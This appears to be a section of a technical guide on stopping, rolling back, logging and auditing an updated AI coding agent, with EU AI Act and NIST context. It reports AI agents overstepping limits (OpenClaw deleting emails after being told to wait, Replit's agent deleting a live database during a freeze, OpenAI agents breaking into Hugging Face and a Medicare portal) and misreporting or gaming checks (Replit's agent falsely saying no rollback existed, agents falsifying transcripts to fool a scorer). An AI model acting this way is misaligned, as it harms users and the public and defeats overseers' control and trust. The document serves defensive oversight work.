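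Killing a process can leave a half-written file or an unfinished update. If no harm is imminent, the programmer can freeze the control group instead, which stops the processes but keeps their memory for inspection.

Revoking a credential also stops anyone who has copied it to another machine. But some services check a credential only when a session begins, so an existing session may stay open. The programmer should try the old token afterwards to confirm that it no longer works, since Cline's staff once deleted the wrong one. Version 2 needs its own token, because revoking a shared one would also stop version 1.

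Cutting the network separates the harness from its model, so the agent cannot choose new actions, but a script that is already deleting local files will keep running. The firewall must close existing connections as well as block new ones. Each of the last three methods misses something that another would stop, so the programmer should use them together in an emergency.

### Why the stop must not depend on the agent

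In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment research at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email. According to Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. It started deleting messages, and her orders to stop had no effect. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her post: "I couldn’t stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended the process by hand. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

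The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue believes that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises older parts of the conversation to save space, and that the summary dropped her instruction. This is plausible, since Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. But the public evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots.

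PC Gamer reports that a reply to Yue claimed the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. She had instead sent messages such as "do not do that". If the reply is right, the harness probably treats that one word as a command and passes everything else to the model as text. A person in a hurry may not remember the exact word, so the bug-report team should have a stop button.

An agent can also obey stop messages too readily. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The paper concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. The stop button for version 2 therefore runs on another machine, under an account that version 2 cannot use, and works only for authorised staff.

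### How a rollback made matters worse at Knight Capital

After a rollback, the old software has to work with whatever the new version left behind and whatever other systems send it. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, learned this on August 1, 2012. Its software was an automated trading system, not an AI agent, but the same mistakes could happen with an agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, describes the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

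Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. The missed server still had the old code, so the flag switched on Power Peg there.

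Starting at about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then sent orders continuously, because an earlier change had disabled Power Peg's check for whether an order was complete.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million.

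The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. It also found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting first would have stopped the losses from growing while staff looked for the cause.

The bug-report agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose version 2 labels a report "ready" when a person should look at it, but version 1 treats "ready" as an instruction to open a pull request. After a rollback, version 1 would open a pull request for every report that version 2 had set aside for a person. The programmer should stop new work, check what version 2 left behind, and then give version 1 a single test report.

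### Reversing what the new version did

A snapshot is a copy of files or other data from a particular moment. *DeltaBox* (2026) lists snapshot restore times of 0.1 to 1 second for a separate Git working copy and 1 to 10 seconds for a Docker container. These methods restore files but not running programs. If a program keeps running after a restore, its memory may no longer match its files, so the programmer should restart it.

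An agent's own state can also remain after a restore. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of model servers that kept stored calculations from abandoned work. These calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding them fixed every case.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's work. Suppose version 2 edits a file at 10:00 and a colleague corrects another paragraph at 10:05. If the programmer then restores the 9:59 snapshot, both the edit and the correction are lost.

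Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this problem as part of a system that sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. Their system classifies actions and requests approval for the riskier ones, while a separate test program made the backups and carried out the recovery. They tried three ways of restoring a file, for a total of 48 trials:

- Restoring the whole snapshot erased a colleague's later work in both scenarios that included such work.
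- A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit.
- A three-way merge compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

They also tested 16 scenarios with Git and SQLite, a small database program. Undoing a commit in the documented way did not fully restore an unfinished merge. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later, although the database then looked as it had at the start. These were small artificial tests without simultaneous edits, so they show ways recovery can fail but not how often it does.

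A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The program can discard every change until it commits the transaction. This protects against a half-finished update, but only within the database. If version 2 sends an email during a transaction, discarding the transaction does not recall the email.

A delayed commit holds back the agent's outside actions. The harness queues actions such as version 2's emails and pull requests, then releases them after a check of the whole task. *Cordon* (2026) describes such a system, and its evaluation covers 45 risky workflows but only five rollback trajectories. Delay works poorly when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, and it gives no protection once the harness has released an action.

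If an action has already taken effect, the team may be able to take a compensating action, such as closing a pull request or refunding a payment. Garcia-Molina and Salem described this approach, called the saga pattern, in 1987. The program records each action with one that would counter it, and after a failure it runs the countering actions in reverse order. If version 2 created a branch and then opened a pull request from it, the harness closes the pull request before deleting the branch.

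*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that uses a log to undo an agent's work instead of asking a model to work out a recovery plan. On complex problems from two benchmarks, it used text about 1.5 to 8 times more efficiently. That figure doesn't measure how often the recovery was correct.

None of these methods works for every action:

| What version 2 did | Possible repair | What the repair cannot reverse |
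|---|---|---|
| Edited a file in its own branch | Restore the file from Git | Any use colleagues have already made of the edit |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | What the recipient has read or done |
| Published a customer's details | Delete the page | Copies, and what readers know |
| Leaked an access token | Revoke it | Whatever someone has already done with it |
| Paid the wrong person | Request a refund | Harm from the delay, and the loss if the person refuses |

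Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the person or program responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Publishing a customer's details fails the last condition, even if there is a perfect backup.

They examined 536 tools and judged that 203 do more than read. They put 115 of these (57%) in the least reversible class. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, because agents may rarely use these tools. The classification is uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI model's help, agreed with only 75, and rated most of the others as harder to reverse.

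### Replit's deleted database

Teams also need to check for themselves what they can recover, rather than rely on the agent's answer. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, a programming service. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

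The freeze was an instruction to the model, but the agent still had permission to change the live database. Lemkin also said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". This remark may not refer to the deletion, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he made it in a video about further errors, which included a database of fictional people.

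When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback included database changes. The model may have had no information about the backups, but its answer sounded certain, and Lemkin could have given up on data that was still there.

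Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Users still need to know what a rollback covers. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves databases unchanged by default. Users can include the development database, but must restore a live database separately.

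### A stop-and-restore drill for the bug-report agent

Before version 2 receives its first real report, the team practises stopping it and repairing its work. The drill uses a copy of the live setup, with a test repository and a token that works only there. A script replaces the model so that the team can repeat the same actions in every drill.

The script edits two files, opens a draft pull request and starts a long command with a child process. It also starts a separate background process, schedules a job to run every minute and keeps a network connection open. Each process writes the time to its own file every second, so the last entry shows when it stopped. A colleague then corrects another paragraph in one of the edited files, and someone on another machine keeps trying a copy of the token. Timing starts when the programmer gives the order to stop.

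These results are fictitious. All times run from the order to stop.

| What the team measures | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|
| Last entry from the command and its child process | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Last entry from the background process | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Last run of the scheduled job | 4 minutes | None after the order |
| Open connection closes | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
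| Code host refuses the token | 1 minute 35 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Programmer finishes repairing the files and pull request | 26 minutes, with the colleague's correction lost | 14 minutes, with the correction intact |
| Version 1 completes a test report | 41 minutes | 22 minutes |

In the first drill, the stop button killed only the harness and its direct descendants. The programmer had to find the background process, the scheduled job and the token by hand. He or she then restored both files from a snapshot, which erased the colleague's correction.

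The team changes the button so that one press stops new reports, closes all of version 2's connections, revokes its token and freezes its virtual machine. Freezing the machine also stops scheduled jobs and lets the team copy the disk for the later audit. The team also bars the restricted account from scheduling jobs. For the repair, the programmer now uses a three-way merge and a written list of compensating actions. On every machine that will run version 1, a second person compares its fingerprint with the recorded one before it starts, the kind of check Knight lacked.

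The second drill is much faster, but the token still works for five seconds. If the programmer takes 17 seconds to notice, understand and decide, as in the earlier example, someone with a copy of the token has 22 seconds to use it. The team must therefore block any action with the token that could cause lasting harm in that time. Most of the 14-minute repair is spent working out what version 2 changed, since copying the files back takes only seconds.

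The team repeats the drill whenever the harness, the permissions or the stop button changes. It also varies the faults because, according to *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, good results with one fault do not guarantee resilience when several occur together. In one variation, the code host stops responding just as the programmer needs to revoke the token. The firewall can still block version 2 from reaching the host, but it cannot block someone elsewhere who has a copy of the token, so the programmer keeps trying to revoke the token until the host confirms that it has been revoked.

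## What should the logs record, and how are they audited?

The log should let someone who wasn't there work out what version 2 did, what it was reacting to and who had allowed it. In the drill, most of the repair time was spent finding out what version 2 had changed, and a better log would shorten that. Logs can also reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the intrusions from its misconfigured evaluations only by searching old records, and OpenAI learned in the same way that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal.

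### What each record should contain

| Field | What an auditor can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Exact version, with a fingerprint of each of its six parts | Which software took the action |
| Task, as the agent received it | Whether the action had anything to do with the job |
| Tool call with its full arguments, and the result with the number of the call | What the agent tried, and what it knew afterwards |
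| Permission decision and the rule behind it | Whether a control checked the action |
| Approval: who gave it, when, for exactly what, and how often the agent has used it | Whether a person authorised this particular action |
| Human interventions, such as pauses and corrections | Whether the agent or a person caused what followed |
| System events | What a command did beyond the text it returned |
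| Synchronised times and a running number | The order of events |

Shah and Kathrotia propose a similar record, written by the harness because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also say each result needs the number of the call that produced it. In a study they cite, one planted line of text defeated a check that trusted statements about origin inside a tool's output. Matching each result to a call the harness had issued solved the problem.

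Existing logs often lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia report that when researchers replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor that checks rules about the order of events, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

The records come from several machines, and if their clocks disagree, events can appear in the wrong order. Suppose a colleague approves a change at 10:00:10 and the harness pushes it at 10:00:20. If the code host's clock runs 30 seconds fast, the host records the approval as 10:00:40, and the agent appears to have pushed the change without permission. The team therefore synchronises the clocks, records every time in UTC (the international reference time), and numbers the records so that events in the same second keep their order.

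This fictitious record describes one shell command from the first stage of the live test:

| Field | Record 214 |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 2, fingerprint 9c1e… |
| Session and task | Session 17, bug report 4821 |
| Times (UTC) | Requested 14:03:12, approved 14:03:31, started 14:03:31, finished 14:03:58 |
| Tool call 31 | Shell: run the date tests in the agent's copy of the repository |
| Model's stated reason | To check that the fix handles leap years |
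| Permission decision | Held, because every shell command needs approval |
| Approval | From the supervising programmer, for this exact command, used once |
| Human intervention | None |
| Result of call 31 | 46 tests passed; full output stored under fingerprint 51d0… |
| System events | 3 processes started, 212 files opened, no writes outside the repository, no connections |
| Fingerprint of record 213 | e07b… |

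The stated reason is only the model's own account, so the auditor compares it with the command and the system events.

The logs should record more than tool calls. When the harness shortens a long conversation, Shah and Kathrotia want it to record which of the user's instructions survived and where to find the full text. Such a record could have shown whether Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction that way. The harness should also save the complete prompt the model received. According to InfoQ, after Anthropic announced that it had removed the length limits from Claude Code's prompt, a Reddit user reported that they were still there. A team that logs the full prompt can check such a report itself.

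### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can hide what it did, and some agents have tried to do this. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked hard on ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents whose reasoning it read were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators.

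The bug-report agent's harness sends each record immediately to a store on another machine. The harness's account can add records but can't change or delete them, and the restricted account that runs the shell can't reach the store at all. The eBPF recorder sends its system events separately. If an agent falsifies a command's result in the harness's log, the system events may still contain the real command, which would let an auditor find the contradiction.

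A **hash chain** makes later changes to the log detectable. Each record carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so the fingerprint of record n is

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is a hash function. Suppose someone edits record 214 to remove a forbidden connection. The record's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in record 215. To hide the edit, the person would have to rewrite record 215, which changes the fingerprint in record 216, and so on to the end of the log.

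Someone with full control of the store could rewrite every record, or delete the last few and leave a shorter chain with no visible break. The store therefore sends its latest record number and fingerprint to a separate account every few minutes. If the log later ends before that number or has a different fingerprint there, the auditor knows someone has tampered with it.

The chain does not help if the harness wrote a false record or never recorded an event. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their design leaves two such problems open. An agent might act through a route that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events.

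### Privacy and cost

A complete log contains everything the agent has read, including any customer details in the bug reports. Qi and colleagues therefore list the removal of personal data alongside tamper-evident records in their account of agent oversight. These aims conflict because deleting a customer's details from record 214 at their request would break the chain that makes tampering evident.

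The team can avoid this by keeping the full text in a separate encrypted store and only its fingerprint (a hash) in the chain. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash may reveal something short, such as an email address, because anyone can compute the hashes of likely addresses and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this, since nobody can compute it without the secret key. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers in the log.

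Deleting records still leaves the auditor with less evidence, because a fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't restore a lost one. If an agent has a memory that lasts between sessions, Shah and Kathrotia say the team must keep the conversations behind each stored memory for as long as the memory exists, so that its origin can be traced. Legal retention periods may also limit what the team can delete.

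For a small team, the time spent reading logs is a much larger expense than storage. If an auditor needs 20 minutes per bug report, the 40 reports in the first two stages of the live test take about 13 hours to audit. In the third stage, version 2 handles about 25 reports a week, which take about eight hours to audit. If version 2 takes over all 100 weekly reports, auditing every one would take 33 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. The team can therefore read every trajectory early in the test and switch to samples later.

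### Checking that nothing is missing

The auditor first verifies the chain against the fingerprints in the separate account. Every bug report should have a start and an end in the log, and every tool call should have a result. The number of model requests should match the gateway's count.

These checks can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded, so the auditor also takes effects listed in other logs and looks for the matching records in the agent's log. The code host's audit log lists every pull request and branch change, and the firewall's log lists every attempted connection. If 100 randomly chosen effects all have matching records, up to about 3% of all effects could still lack one, by the rule of three.

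METR ran a similar check on the Hugging Face records. The agents had left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so METR had records of only a little over 90% of the activity.

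A search of the logs for known signs of trouble will tend to miss agents that did something unexpected. METR first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler test, whether the agent had used the main message board, and substantially revised its report.

### Comparing the versions

The auditor next compares version 2 with version 1 across all their sessions, because a change that is hard to notice in one session can be obvious in thousands. For example, Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of Claude Code covered 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower.

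Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem confirmed that three changes to the software around the model had made the agent worse. InfoQ says Laurenzo's findings closely fit those causes, but notes that the postmortem does not verify every claim in her report. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, had not changed. The logs could show that the agent's behavior had changed, but anyone who blamed the model itself would have been wrong.

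If Laurenzo did different work in the later sessions, that could explain part of the shift. The bug-report team avoids this problem by running both versions side by side.

Laurenzo's files averaged about 34 tool calls each, which is enough to measure this kind of shift without interpreting the model's reasoning. For each bug report, the team can count how many files the agent opened before its first edit and how often it edited a file it had not read. If version 2 reads half as many files as version 1 before editing, the auditor should check whether version 2's fixes fail more often in review.

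### Alerts and random samples

The auditor then reads every alert, including those the programmer dismissed, and the reason for each dismissal. Several dismissed alerts may concern the same behaviour, which is hard to notice when handling them one at a time.

A random sample of the remaining sessions provides a check on the monitor. The sample measures common faults well. If 10 of 200 sampled sessions contain a certain fault, its true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. But the sample is likely to miss rare faults.

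Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are bad and the auditor reads 200 at random. Each bad session has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the auditor has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing all ten.

| Sessions read, out of 10,000 | Chance of including at least one of the 10 bad ones |
|---|---|
| 200 | 18% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,600 | 95% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad session they read. If the auditor recognises only half, the chance of finding one in a sample of 200 falls to about 10%.

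Choosing which sessions to read can help far more than reading a few more. Suppose all ten bad sessions are among the 1,000 in which the agent tried to open a network connection. An auditor who reads 200 of those 1,000 has an 89% chance of including at least one bad session. But if the bad sessions are elsewhere, the auditor will find none of them. The auditor should therefore split the time between suspicious groups and a random sample of all sessions, and use only the random sample to estimate rates.

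### Finding the cause

Finding a bad action is often easier than finding its cause. Suppose the person who filed the report asks version 2 not to change a settings file. At step 40, the tests print so much text that they fill the model's context window. At step 41, the harness shortens the conversation and drops the request. At step 60, version 2 edits the file. An auditor could reasonably blame any of the three steps, and each would lead to a different repair: limiting the tests' output, preserving instructions when the harness shortens the conversation, or blocking edits to the file.

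Automated methods have done badly at finding errors in agent logs. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs by groups of agents, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. They add that models able to read very long texts also performed poorly on TRAIL, a collection of agent records in which people had marked the errors.

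These were early attempts, and current models may do better than 14.2%. Better records may also help. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 240 trajectories and report that they could use their more detailed records to locate causes and find violations that were missing from logs of tool calls alone. They tested their own design on faults they had chosen, so the gain on real failures could be smaller.

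METR's experience suggests that newer models still need close checking. Its investigators gave much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

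GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model deliberately misleading the investigators, but could not rule it out. The bug-report team should use a different model from the one version 2 uses for such work, and have a person read the original records behind every important finding.

The team can also test a proposed cause. In the example, the auditor suspects the shortened conversation, so the team replays the report ten times as it happened and ten times with the request restored after step 41. If version 2 changes the settings file in eight of the first ten runs and one of the second ten, chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time.

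The team then turns the finding into a permanent test. The test feeds the harness a long conversation that contains a prohibition, fills the working memory with test output, and checks that the prohibition is still in the next prompt. Ordinary code can do this without calling a model, so the test can run on every future change to the harness. The team also adds the original report to its replay set.

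Old logs can also serve as tests for new monitors. OpenAI claims in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but a company can easily design a monitor that catches an incident it already knows about. The bug-report team should also run any new rule on several weeks of ordinary logs to count false alarms.

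### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's reconstruction of the incident shows that it had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation |
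| July 5 | After an internal service fails, staff discover that someone or something has taken control of it, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security tool raises another alert at OpenAI |
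| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

The June 27 alert worked technically. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, incident response leaders still did not understand how significant the agents' communication was even after the July 5 alert. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

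One company's logs were not enough to connect the intrusion at Hugging Face to the agents. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left with an outside service. Hugging Face's own investigation had already led it to replace two of those credentials, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. This is a good reason to record the outside addresses an agent contacts and the credentials it uses, preferably as keyed hashes, so that investigators can match another organisation's evidence to the right session.

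Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their answers, and their written reasoning shows they recognised this was outside their task.

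The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover all of the missing times in the time available. The investigators had to estimate them, and they checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also used about $400,000 in credits for AI models, roughly $300 per transcript. A harness that records when each action happens would have spared them part of this work.

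### The Medicare portal

The access to data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It got around the restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

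Information Age's earlier article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the access to June 18. Both dates can be correct, because 4 a.m. on June 19 in Sydney is still June 18 in UTC. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the access by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company had begun looking for such behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed the responsible agency on September 10, four weeks after documenting the access, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and staff did not confirm the weakness until September 15. Prime Minister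 Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Searching billions of old logs is expensive. By early August, OpenAI had used AI models to examine more than 7 billion logs in its Hugging Face investigation, which took 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that three infrastructure experts valued that computing time at $4 million to $15 million, and considers about $7 million likely. These estimates don't cover finding the Medicare access. OpenAI may also have diverted computers from research instead of spending extra money.

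The search cost $7 million, or about a tenth of a cent per log. Scanning each session as it ends might cost about the same per log and could reveal an intrusion within hours instead of weeks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why an AI company wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly.

OpenAI was already using a model to review its coding agents' sessions after they ended and send suspicious ones to people, as IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* reported in March 2026. But OpenAI's technical report says that such monitoring had concentrated on coding rather than research work, such as the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company now aims to monitor every use in which a model has tools.

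The bug-report team can scan each of version 2's sessions on the day it ends, starting with the replay and sandbox runs, because an agent can also reach outside systems during tests. The team also keeps a list of security contacts for every outside service the agent can reach. If an audit finds unauthorised access, a named person phones the service's contact that day and keeps trying until someone confirms receiving the warning.

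## What do laws and standards require?

A supervised live test is not legally required for most agents, but it is good practice. The EU's AI Act requires parts of such a test for systems it classifies as high-risk, which would include an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not the bug-report agent. In the United States, federal agencies must control changes to their software, and makers of medical devices can get some updates approved in advance. National cybersecurity agencies have also published non-binding advice on agents.

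### Who has duties under the EU AI Act?

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can therefore be both provider and deployer. Companies outside the EU also have duties if the system's output is for use in the EU.

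Under the EU AI Act, an agent is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The ability to act doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. Annex III covers uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still drafts in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss, so some borderline cases are uncertain.

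Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general start date is still August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so the articles on live testing, monitoring after release and incident reports already formally apply. They probably have little effect for now, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

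### When does an update count as a new system?

The Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the high-risk requirements, after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition is based on the effect of a change rather than its size, so adding one sentence to a prompt could qualify. But it does not specify how much a system's accuracy, for example, would have to change.

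An update can also bring an older system under the high-risk rules for the first time, because a system already in service when those rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption may tempt companies to keep using an old version when a new one would be safer. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

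For a high-risk system, the main duties that bear on a changed version are:

| Duty | What the Act requires | Start date for Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | People can monitor, override and stop the system | December 2, 2027 |
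| Live testing before release (Article 60) | The provider follows an approved plan, with the consent of the people affected | August 2, 2026 |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | August 2, 2026 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | The provider reports serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, and sooner for deaths or major disruption of infrastructure | August 2, 2026 |

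Six months is a short time to keep logs. In August 2026, Anthropic found an intrusion that one of its models had committed in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have lost the evidence.

The duty to report is also narrower than the bug-report team's criteria for stopping its test. To count as a serious incident, an event must lead to actual harm, such as serious damage to someone's health or property, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An attempt that a firewall blocked would not normally count, although the team would stop its test over one.

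Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text in force, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the Act's original wording.

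Article 60 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering the live test described here. The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before release, but it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

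### NIST's controls on changes, logs and monitoring

*Special Publication 800-53* is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must apply controls from it to their information systems, and some contractors have to do the same under their contracts. Other companies can use it voluntarily. NIST didn't write the catalogue for agents, but several controls fit an agent update well:

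| Control | What it asks for | Example from version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration change control (CM-3) | Review each proposed change, approve or reject it, and keep a record | A named person approves the shell |
| Impact analyses (CM-4) | Work out the effects on security and privacy before making the change | The reviewer finds that the shell could read the access token |
| Access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Limit who can change the system | The agent's account cannot edit the monitors |
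| Content of audit records (AU-3) | Record what happened, when, where, with what result, and who or what was involved | Each shell command gets a full record |
| Audit record review (AU-6) | Look through the records for unusual activity and report it | A colleague audits each stage of the test |
| Protection of audit information (AU-9) | Prevent unauthorised reading, editing and deletion | The logs go to a store that the agent cannot alter |
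| System monitoring (SI-4) | Watch for attacks and unauthorised connections | The firewall reports each blocked connection |

Change control covers only changes that somebody proposes. An unannounced change to version 2's hosted model would bypass this step, so the team would have to notice it through monitoring.

NIST is still developing material specifically for agents. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which adapt the catalogue's controls to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. Early in 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents and then announced an initiative on agent standards.

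### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on AI agents. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), describes the relevant standards as immature. The NIST documents it recommends, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, are general.

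Much of the advice matches the bug-report team's plan. Organisations should give an agent more access and independence in phases, and reduce both after failures. They should repeat evaluations when the agent's tools, model or access change, keep earlier versions ready for a rollback, and deny agents write access to logs. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A request from an agent to delete a log should wait until a person has reviewed it.

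The agencies don't say how many clean runs a team needs before starting another phase, or how often a monitor may miss a problem. A team could therefore follow every recommendation and still expand a test far too early.

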